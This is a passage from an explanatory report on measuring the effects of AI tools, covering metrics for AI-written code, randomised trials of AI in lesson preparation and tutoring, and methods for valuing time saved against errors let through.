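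Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code for them mostly did badly, while those who asked it to explain the code or the underlying ideas scored about as well as the group without AI. But participants chose their own approach, and the curious ones might have learned more anyway. The test also came straight after a single short task, so it doesn't show how much a developer learns over a year of working with AI, and it doesn't apply directly to experienced developers using tools they already know.

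A team that counts only finished tasks will not notice this loss, because its junior developers deliver as much as before. The loss becomes visible only when they have to diagnose a failure that the AI can't.

### Counting tokens, lines and merged changes

Many companies still judge AI by how much it produces. The crudest measure is the number of tokens each person uses, as on Meta's leaderboard. Companies pay for tokens, yet if two developers fix the same bug and one uses ten times as many, the less efficient developer ranks higher. A count can put pressure on people even when it has no official consequences, as the worries of some Amazon employees showed.

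Lines of code at least measure something the company receives, but a program that does the same job in fewer lines is usually easier to maintain. DORA's 2026 report repeats the engineers' saying that code is a liability, not an asset. The Rust version of Bun had about 245,000 more lines than the version it replaced, but this 46% increase doesn't mean that it was 46% more useful.

Companies often announce the share of their code that AI writes. Borg and colleagues cite 2025 statements from Microsoft, Meta and Google that put it at roughly a third of new code. This share can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and then also has an agent write 3,000 lines of automated tests. AI now writes 75% of the code, but the developer writes as much as before. The percentage would be the same whether the tests were valuable or nearly useless.

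Companies also calculate the share of code written by AI in different ways. Faros calls AI the "primary author" of code in most organisations it studied. Its evidence is the number of teams in which most people use AI every week, and a rise from 20% to 60% in the proportion of AI suggestions that developers accept. Neither figure measures how much of the code AI wrote. A developer can accept 60% of the suggestions and still write most of the program, and can later delete suggestions they accepted.

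Merged pull requests are a better measure because another person has usually agreed that the change belongs in the program. They lose this advantage when reviewers are overwhelmed and teams merge more changes unread. Finished tasks and epics are better still because they reflect what the team set out to do, although the count depends on how large the team makes each task.

Tests of the AI models themselves have the same problem. Most coding benchmarks count how often a model's code passes a set of automatic checks. In 2025 METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models from its first trial with developers. The code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the changes that METR examined was good enough to merge as it stood. They lacked documentation or tests of their own, or were badly written. The model is long out of date,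 but the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge explains why some newer benchmarks measure whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, which is closer to what a company needs to know.

A maintainer who accepts a change still can't tell whether it will fail under heavy use next month or whether users want it. The odds that users want it are poor. DORA's calculator assumes, based on research on online experiments, that only about a third of the features companies release increase their revenue.

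## Do AI tools in schools save teachers time, and do pupils learn more?

AI tools save teachers some time on lesson preparation, but there is no good evidence that their pupils learn more as a result. Pupils who study with AI usually get more answers right while they have it. When researchers test them without it, the results range from clear harm to small gains.

Learning is easier to measure than health, because a school can test every pupil at the end of a term. But the test shows what pupils have learned only if they take it without AI.

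### What ChatGPT did for science teachers

The best evidence on teachers' time comes from England. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. Teachers at half the schools, chosen at random, used ChatGPT and an online guide to it when preparing lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. The researchers asked the other teachers not to use generative AI for this work. They randomly assigned schools rather than individual teachers because science teachers often plan together and might have shared ChatGPT's output with colleagues in the other group.

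In the last five weeks, after they had had time to learn the tool, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation. Teachers without it spent 81.5 minutes, so the saving was 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

These times are self-reported, but teachers only had to record in a weekly diary how long they worked, not estimate how much time they saved.

Still, the saving is surprisingly large for the amount of use. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the diaries covered about five hours of teaching a week and that teachers typically used ChatGPT for about a third of those lessons. They mostly used it for one or two activities in a lesson, such as writing a quiz. A third of 81.5 minutes is about 27 minutes, so if those lessons needed an average amount of preparation, ChatGPT would have removed nearly all of it. Teachers probably used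 it for the lessons that needed the most work, since many science departments already have slides for the rest. Some may also have recorded less time because they expected ChatGPT to save them time.

A panel of science teachers ranked a sample of the lesson resources without knowing how their colleagues had made them, and the rankings showed no difference in quality between the two groups. This is weak evidence that quality was unaffected, because the researchers received fewer resources than they had hoped for, and teachers chose which ones to send, so they probably sent their best. The trial's main funder, the Education Endowment Foundation, concludes that teachers could save time without reducing the quality of their lessons, but the panel judged worksheets and slides rather than lessons.

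The trial did not measure what pupils learned. The foundation had originally asked for pupils' attainment as the primary outcome, but Roy, Aston and colleagues explain in the trial's study plan why they chose preparation time instead. They would have needed 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a science test. Only about a third of the test would have covered topics taught that term, so they would have had to detect an effect of about 0.07. The number of schools needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so they would have needed roughly 1,270 schools.

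Evaluators rarely document so clearly how time saved came to replace the outcome a funder wanted. This trial's evaluators had sound reasons, and reducing teachers' workload is worthwhile in itself, but the trial can't support a claim about pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation's summary page for the trial, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, shows a dash instead of a number in the standard field for pupils' months of extra progress.

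The closest evidence to a result for pupils comes from a survey of 68 teachers in the ChatGPT group. 35% agreed that ChatGPT had helped them engage their pupils, 16% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Poet and Aston also write that three-quarters felt it had a positive impact on their teaching, but those teachers had agreed with a statement about their lesson planning. Teachers said they mostly spent the saved time on other planning and teaching tasks, or worked less.

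### Why a survey found 5.9 hours

A much larger estimate comes from the United States, where the polling company Gallup surveyed 2,232 public-school teachers in spring 2025. The 32% who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* calls this an "AI dividend".

That is 14 times the English saving, but the two figures cover different work. The English trial measured only preparation time for one subject and two year groups. Gallup asked about nine tasks, including making tests, marking, analysing data and administrative work. If the English teachers had saved time at the same rate over 20 hours of teaching a week, they would have saved about an hour and 40 minutes on preparation. Marking and paperwork could account for some of the remaining difference.

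The teachers also differed in why they used AI. Gallup's weekly users had chosen to use it often, presumably because it suited their work, whereas the English teachers used ChatGPT because their school had been assigned to it. Even within Gallup's survey, monthly users estimated that they saved only 2.9 hours.

Finally, Gallup's full report, *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), explains that teachers estimated how many hours AI saved or added, and Gallup summed the estimates across tasks. The software developers in METR's study got this kind of estimate badly wrong. If teachers tend to overestimate the saving on each task, those errors add up in the total.

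The "six weeks" in Ash's title also overstates the time saved. Saving 5.9 hours a week over a 37.4-week school year comes to about 221 hours, which is six weeks only if a teacher works 37 hours a week. Teachers work 50 hours a week on average, according to Gallup's own report, so the saving is about four and a half weeks.

The 5.9-hour figure may be roughly right for enthusiastic users, but it isn't evidence of what a school would gain by giving AI to everyone.

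### When teachers use AI, what happens to their pupils?

A trial in Turkey did measure pupils' results. For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers at a chain of middle and high schools either to receive an AI assistant or to teach as usual. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in spring 2025, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Teachers mainly used the assistant to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

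Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Their marks did not change on average, but both marks and confidence fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers. An outside body ran the exams, so differences in how teachers graded can't explain the lower marks.

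The result for weaker teachers is less certain than the others because it comes from a subgroup. Its cause is also unclear, because the researchers did not watch lessons or examine the materials. Sungu suspects that strong teachers revise what the AI produces and weaker ones use it unchanged. If so, training might help. But *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that only 18% of American teachers in a 2026 Gallup survey said they had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI.

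Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared one customised assistant with whatever teachers would have used anyway. Its results may understate the effect of AI, good or bad.

In *Efficient ≠ Good*, the education psychologist Paul Kirschner uses the trial to argue that saving teachers' time is not the same as improving learning. He is right about the principle, but average attainment did not fall in the trial, so it supports the claim that AI-assisted teaching is duller more strongly than the claim that pupils learn less from it.

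### Why practice scores mislead

An unassisted test is one that pupils take without AI after working or studying with it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a large Turkish high school that shows why such tests are needed. The researchers gave some of nearly 1,000 pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about 50 classes in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

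One group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second had GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints rather than answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes.

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Unassisted exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These are relative changes. If pupils without AI solved four practice problems out of ten, those with GPT Base would have solved about six and those with GPT Tutor about nine. If pupils without AI then scored 60 on the exam, those who practised with GPT Base would have scored about 50.

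Pupils who used either AI tool did very well in practice, and those who studied from the textbook without AI did worst. In the exam, neither AI group did better than the textbook group. The practice scores also didn't show that GPT Base would do harm.

Practice scores mislead because they measure the pupil and the AI together. Suppose a pupil can solve a share k of the problems alone, and the AI supplies the answer to a share a of the rest. The practice score is then

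practice score = k + (1 − k) × a

A pupil who can solve 40% of practice problems alone and gets answers to a third of the rest from an AI tool will score 60%. If she comes to rely on the tool so much that she can solve only 33% alone, she will still score about 55% in practice, well above the 40% she would have scored without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think she was doing well.

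Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". Pupils who had used AI also overestimated what they had learned, according to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the problem too. Anthropic's experiment with developers learning a new programming library had a similar result.

The harm depends on the tool's design. GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of it but did not produce a gain. Oreopoulos, whose own trials are described below, suggests pupils may have lost interest once they realised GPT Tutor would not give them the answers.

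The experiment was short and the model is now old. A better model would probably raise practice scores further because it would get more answers right, but that alone would not help a pupil in an exam.

### Khanmigo: almost every pupil tried it, but few used it much

Khan Academy is a non-profit website with lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the two together over two school years at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades kept their usual remedial teaching.

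Pupils in the chosen grades did about 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, and their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. An effect of 0.08 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The lower estimate combines both years, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The higher estimate (0.084) covers only the second year, and its interval runs from almost zero to about 0.16. Both estimates include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 for pupils who stayed the whole second year, assuming the programme helped only pupils who were still attending.

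This is a useful gain for about $15 per pupil per year. The best one-on-one human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, but costs several thousand dollars.

The AI tutor probably contributed little to the gain. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI estimated that each hour of practice in a year raises scores by 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and by 0.0086 in the classes that practised most effectively. Pupils in the trial's second year practised for 10.8 hours on average, which at those rates would raise their scores by between 0.05 and 0.09 without AI. The measured effect of 0.084 is within that range, so Khan Academy alone could explain the whole gain. The earlier study wasn't randomised and took place in other schools, so this comparison can't rule out a contribution from Khanmigo.

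Records of pupils' activity in the second year are consistent with this. Among the 563 pupils whose messages the researchers could match to their exercises, the median pupil wrote to Khanmigo on only a third of practice days. That pupil also wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Yet 96% of the 563 had sent it at least one message, so a company reporting on its product could truthfully say that almost every pupil had used the AI tutor.

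The messages themselves were mostly brief:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Khanmigo asks questions that call for a bare answer, so a pupil who gives one isn't necessarily being lazy. But pupils seldom explained what confused them. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, and how often pupils wrote to it did not detectably change.

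Pupils who mastered more skills on the site improved more on the test. After accounting for skills mastered, the researchers found no greater improvement among pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned pupils to chat more. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from structured practice, which seems right.

The test may overstate the programme's benefit, because Khan Academy used each pupil's previous score on it to choose exercises that closely matched what the test measures. The researchers had also named Tennessee's annual state test as a main outcome. That test has no link to Khan Academy, so its results will be a good check, but they were not final when the paper came out in August 2026.

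### NUMI: fewer questions, and perhaps more learning

The second trial took place in the same county and came out the same month. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built their own practice site, NUMI, so that they could offer it with or without an AI tutor. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils used it for one lesson in March 2026 and took a short test a week later.

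All the pupils had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. A randomly chosen half also had the AI tutor, which could help with the first step and walked pupils through the problem after a mistake. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned half the pupils to a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

Pupils with AI attempted fewer questions. In the first exercise, they completed about one fewer without the mastery rule and about three fewer with it. If the researchers had judged the AI tutor by exercises completed, as schools and vendors often do, it would have looked like a failure.

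The AI did seem to help pupils recover from mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after an error. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. These figures are less reliable than the results of the later test because they compare only pupils who made mistakes, and the AI affected which pupils made them.

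On that test, 40.2% of pupils who had practised with AI under the mastery rule correctly answered the question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without AI. If the AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 15 (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question about a topic they had not practised, so the AI probably did not just make pupils more confident or better at taking tests.

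Three percentage points is small, but one lesson of practice without AI raised scores on the first exercise by only about four points, so the AI may have added almost as much as the practice did. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the result suggestive. They had good reason to focus on the first exercise, because nearly every pupil reached it, whereas the AI slowed pupils down so much that fewer reached the second. But they also looked at other questions and groups, which makes a single borderline result weaker evidence. Without the mastery rule, the AI had almost no effect on later learning.

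The clearest result is that, among pupils without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three answers in a row right by 28.7 percentage points and kept pupils on the first exercise nearly seven minutes longer, but did not improve their test scores a week later.

Chance can explain part of this. A pupil with a 50% chance of getting each question right has a 12.5% chance of getting the first three right. Over ten questions, her chance of getting three in a row at some point rises to about 51%, even if she learns nothing. Some pupils may also have understood the method during the lesson and forgotten it within the week. If a site counts a topic as "mastered" after three correct answers in a row, the number of pupils who reach mastery may mostly reflect how long they kept trying.

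### Trials with better results

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics site Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the site offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor worked alone. In others, the AI model LearnLM drafted each message, and a human tutor approved or edited it before the pupil saw it.

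| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On pupils' second attempt at a question, human tutoring was 26 percentage points better than a hint. On the next topic, where pupils had not yet had help, its advantage was under five points. Measuring only the second attempt would have overstated how much pupils learned, because most of the apparent learning was help with that particular question.

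On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 points better with LearnLM and a human tutor than with a human tutor alone, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial is good evidence that LearnLM with a human tutor was better than a hint, but weaker evidence that it was better than a human tutor alone. Google and Eedi also have an interest in the result.

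In the trial, tutors checked LearnLM's drafts and approved 76.4% of them with tiny changes or none. A later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. But tutors often stepped in when LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. The trial did not test LearnLM without tutors, so it does not support the suggestion in Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

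SCALE also describes Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to send. In a trial with 1,000 elementary pupils, those whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to nine points more likely if the tutor was inexperienced or poorly rated. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, weaker teachers did worse with AI. One possible reason for the difference is that a tutor in a live chat sees at once whether a suggestion works, while a teacher who prints an AI-written worksheet may not.

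Oreopoulos and Low cite two trials with larger effects. At 11 schools in Ghana, two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised pupils' progress by about 0.36 standard deviations. At Harvard, physics students learned roughly twice as much from an AI tutor built for their course as from a well-designed class, though they took the test immediately afterwards.

An AI tutor can also choose what a student practises next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot. Half, chosen at random, worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, software picked each problem according to how the student had been answering and what they had said to the chatbot.

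The second group did better in the final exam. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the researchers described the difference as equal to six to nine months of extra schooling, although Chung acknowledged that this was "not a perfect estimate". Taken literally, the figure would mean that changing the order of the problems in a five-month after-school course added the equivalent of more than five months of schooling.

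Students with personalised problems also practised about twice as long, roughly an hour per module compared with half an hour or less. If better-chosen problems made them want to continue, the extra practice is a benefit of the software. But because they practised longer, the trial can't show whether they learned more per hour. All the students had volunteered for the course and many were highly motivated, so pupils in a remedial class might respond differently.

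### Which comparison isolates the AI?

These studies compare different things, and only some of them isolate the effect of the AI itself, though news reports tend to present them all as tests of AI tutoring.

| Study | Pupils with the tool had | The others had | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish mathematics | GPT-4 during practice | Textbooks and notes | Access to a chatbot |
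| Khanmigo | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Usual remedial lessons | The whole programme |
| NUMI | A practice site with an AI tutor | The same site without AI | The AI tutor |
| LearnLM | A human tutor checking AI drafts | A human tutor alone | The drafts |
| Taipei | A chatbot and personalised problems | The same chatbot and fixed problems | The choice of problems |

The Khanmigo trial can't isolate the tutor's effect because the two groups also practised differently. At 14 of the 18 schools, remedial classes in the comparison grades used other practice software, which did not necessarily match exercises to each pupil's test scores as Khan Academy did. The Taipei trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no chatbot, since everyone had one.

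NUMI comes closest to isolating the effect of an AI tutor that pupils use directly, because the lessons and exercises were the same with and without it. It found a gain of about three percentage points, which may be due to chance, and the result covers only one lesson and one test question. The Khanmigo trial lasted two years but tested Khanmigo as part of a package, so the tutor's own effect can't be separated. To measure that effect over a longer period, a school district that already pays for Khan Academy would need to give some classes Khanmigo and others only the exercises for a year, then test both groups without AI.

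## What is a saved hour worth?

A saved hour is worth whatever somebody does with it, minus the harm from any mistakes missed because the work was faster. If a tired doctor spends the hour resting, the rest is enough to justify saving it. If an employer expects the hour to produce more valuable work, someone has to check that it does, and the gain is often much smaller than the time saved suggests.

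Two methods from 2026 help calculate the value of a saved hour. METR's method compares the value of a whole day's work with and without AI, and Lijo's weighs the minutes saved against the extra errors.

### Where the time goes

A tool bought to relieve staff has to give them time they can use. A doctor who saves a minute on each of 20 notes may get home 20 minutes earlier, or may get 20 one-minute gaps between patients. At the five American medical centres described earlier, clinicians with scribes spent less time in the record, but their work outside scheduled hours hardly changed and they saw only slightly more patients. So most of the saved time apparently stayed within the working day but was spent away from the computer, where no log recorded what they did.

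In Singapore, observers saw clinicians use the saved time for the rest of the visit. The science teachers in England who prepared lessons with ChatGPT said they mostly spent it on other planning and teaching, or worked less. Working less helps the teacher straight away, but extra planning helps pupils only if it improves a lesson.

Rest can also save an employer money, because exhausted staff leave. If a scribe costs $3,000 per doctor per year and replacing a doctor costs $300,000, the scribe pays for itself by keeping one doctor in a hundred from leaving each year, even if no patient gets healthier. A single hospital would struggle to confirm this saving. By the formula used earlier for medication errors, a trial would need about 9,500 doctors in each arm to detect a fall in yearly departures from 7% to 6%.

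### Faster tasks and a more valuable day

When AI makes a task faster, people usually do more of it, so "how much faster am I?" has more than one answer. In a note from May 2026, METR separates speed uplift, which is how much faster a given list of tasks gets done with AI, from value uplift, which is how much more valuable the person's whole output becomes. Speed uplift depends on the list. It can contain the old tasks, which the person would do on a typical day without AI, or the new tasks, which the person chooses once AI is available. Under some simplifying assumptions,

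speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour workday between documents and code changes. AI doubles her speed on code changes but doesn't help with documents.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at one hour each | 4, at one hour each |
| Code changes | 4, at one hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

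The old tasks took her eight hours and would take six with AI, so the speed uplift on them is 8/6, or 33%. The new tasks take eight hours and would take 12 without AI, which gives 12/8, or 50%. For the value of a day's work, METR assumes

value = √(documents × code changes)

By this formula, a day without documents is worth nothing, however much code the engineer writes. The engineer's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an increase of 41%.

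The order of the three figures follows from her choices. With AI, she could finish the old tasks in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. She prefers four documents and eight code changes, so that mix is worth at least as much to her, and her value uplift is at least 33%. Without AI, she could have produced two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours. She preferred four of each, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and the uplift is at most 50%.

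The limits move apart as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%.

Where the value falls between the limits depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), the draft behind METR's note, considers a person who becomes five times faster at tasks that used to take a tenth of the working day. If the person needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, output rises by only 8.7%, because the other nine-tenths of the work still takes as long (1 / (0.9 + 0.1/5) ≈ 1.087). If the person keeps spending a tenth of the day on the faster tasks, output rises by 17.5%. If more of the faster work can fairly easily replace the other work, output rises by 40%.

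Speed uplift on new tasks is most misleading for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week's work goes at normal speed, so the speed uplift on the week's tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But the researcher never thought the website was worth 120 hours of work. If it is worth about as much as what those four hours would otherwise have produced, the value of the week has not changed.

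Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. One of them had begun building personal apps that would once have taken months, and they conclude that this added only modestly to the value of his output. Their explanation is plausible, but people may also overestimate how much faster they are, as the developers in METR's study did.

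The order of the three figures is reliable only if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR points out that people act on the speed-ups they perceive, that they may spend time on a tool to learn it, and that employers find it hard to reward the right thing. For example, a programmer whose boss watches token counts may not choose the most valuable tasks.

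A mistaken belief can completely change the order. Suppose the engineer thinks AI helps mainly with documents, so she writes seven documents and two code changes. These take eight hours and would take nine without AI, so the speed uplift on her new tasks is 12.5%, compared with 33% on the old ones. The value of her day is √(7 × 2) ≈ 3.74, about 6% less than before she had AI, even though no task takes her longer than it used to.

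The method can also count rest. Cunningham and Whitfill treat leisure as one of the things a person can choose, so an hour off counts as an hour of value. If a scribe saves a doctor a minute on each of 20 visits and she still sees 20 patients, she gains 20 minutes. If she chooses to see 22, the benefit to her, by her own judgment, is worth between 20 and 22 minutes of leisure. If the hospital adds two 20-minute visits against her wishes, she works 20 minutes longer than she did without the scribe, though the hospital and the two added patients may still consider that a gain.

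### What workers report and what Claude estimates

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while three questions about value had medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Two of these questions were how long respondents would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

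Respondents reported smaller gains in value than in speed, as METR had expected, although the gap was smaller than it had predicted. All these figures are self-reported, and there are several reasons to doubt their size. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in its first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

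The median respondent also remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, about when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Respondents may be right about their own work, but they are relying on the kind of impression that misled the developers in that trial.

In 2025, Anthropic tried to estimate time savings without asking users. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%. Claude has some ability to judge how long work takes. It ranked 1,000 software tasks with recorded times from short to long almost as well as the developers had (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But a conversation doesn't show how long the user later spent checking and finishing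 the work, so Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may be too high.

From these estimates, Anthropic calculated that the models of the time could add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years if the whole economy adopted them. In METR's reconstruction, people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and did those tasks five times as fast. The total gain is then

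0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

or about 1.8% a year over ten years. The logarithm comes from assuming that people go on spending the same share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up.

METR thinks the result is probably too high, even though the 11% is a share of people's old tasks, which might be expected to make it too low. Its reason is that the calculation takes the fivefold speed-up from the particular jobs people brought to Claude and applies it to everything in the same category. Suppose an assistant used to spend an hour a day writing two important memos. Now she spends 50 minutes on them and ten having Claude write summaries that nobody needed before and that would have taken 50 minutes by hand. The conversations show an 80% saving, and memos still take an hour of her day, so the calculation treats her as five times as productive at memo-writing. In fact she has saved ten minutes on the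 important memos and gained some summaries of little value.

METR has not measured how common this is, so its criticism is a reason to distrust the 1.8% figure but does not provide a better estimate. Anthropic itself presents the figure as an exercise, not a prediction.

### Minutes saved and errors let through

A time saving doesn't show whether the work was right. Lijo therefore proposes that researchers report the time saved together with the change in the share of finished work that contains an escaped defect, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. An auditor has to look for errors in both AI-assisted and unassisted work, without knowing which is which.

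If the tool saves time and lets through no more errors, it is an improvement. If it saves time and lets through more, the decision depends on what an error costs. Lijo doesn't set that cost, but calculates the point at which the tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes, or 600 minutes per extra defect. If each defect takes more than ten hours to fix, the tool loses more time than it saves. A design studio and a hospital pharmacy can use the same figure and reach opposite decisions. Health economists have long used this kind of ratio to compare a treatment's cost with its benefit.

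For AI scribes, the calculation shows that a small time saving leaves little room for error. In the UCLA trial, the faster scribe saved 23 seconds per note. If using it led to one extra error in every 100 signed notes, it would only break even if each extra error took up about 38 minutes. That error rate is hypothetical, because the studies described earlier looked for errors in drafts rather than in signed notes.

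For a tool that makes work slower but more accurate, the rule reverses, and the tool is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than the break-even figure. In the first study of AI Consult in Kenya, the median visit took 3.4 minutes longer with the tool, and diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. Dividing 3.4 by 0.06 gives a break-even figure of about 57 minutes per error avoided. Avoiding many of the wrong diagnoses in primary care is worth less than that to the patient, because the illness passes anyway, but avoiding a few is worth far more. The figure is rough because it uses median times and errors that raters judged from the records alone.

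### The consultants who were faster and wrong

An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group is a real case of AI saving time but causing errors. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with the GPT-4 of spring 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of them developed and marketed an idea for a shoe, a task that suited the model. Within this group, those with AI worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers roughly a third higher.

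The other 373 had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
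| GPT-4 with introduction | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

Consultants who had GPT-4 and the introduction saved 11.5 minutes each and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, which is about 47 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer (11.5 / 0.245). Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade. The firm would still come out about two minutes ahead per task if a supervisor caught every wrong answer and somebody redid each of those tasks in 38 minutes, but not if the client invested in the wrong brand.

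A supervisor might not catch the wrong answers, either. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored recommendations on how coherent and persuasive they were. Those written with GPT-4 and the introduction averaged 7.3 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for those written without AI. AI raised the score even among people who had chosen the wrong brand. So a firm that judged its consultants by speed and how well their reports read would have preferred the group that was wrong most often.

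The 47-minute figure can't be applied to consulting in late 2026, because the model is long out of date and the researchers picked a task it would fail. But the experiment shows that people can be faster and more persuasive with AI while getting more answers wrong, and that measuring only the time they took would not reveal the errors.

### Why less checking looks like speed

Lijo illustrates the problem with two analysts who start from the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A study that measured only the time to finish would credit the second analyst with saving 28 more minutes, although someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

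Lijo also has a mathematical model of how much checking is worthwhile. The longer someone checks a faulty draft, the more likely they are to find the fault, but each extra minute helps less than the one before:

chance of finding the fault in V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time a worker takes to find a fault when a draft has one. Suppose κ is five minutes, a fault takes ten minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and a missed fault wastes 600 minutes. If one draft in ten is faulty, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and about 0.85% of the finished work will contain a fault.

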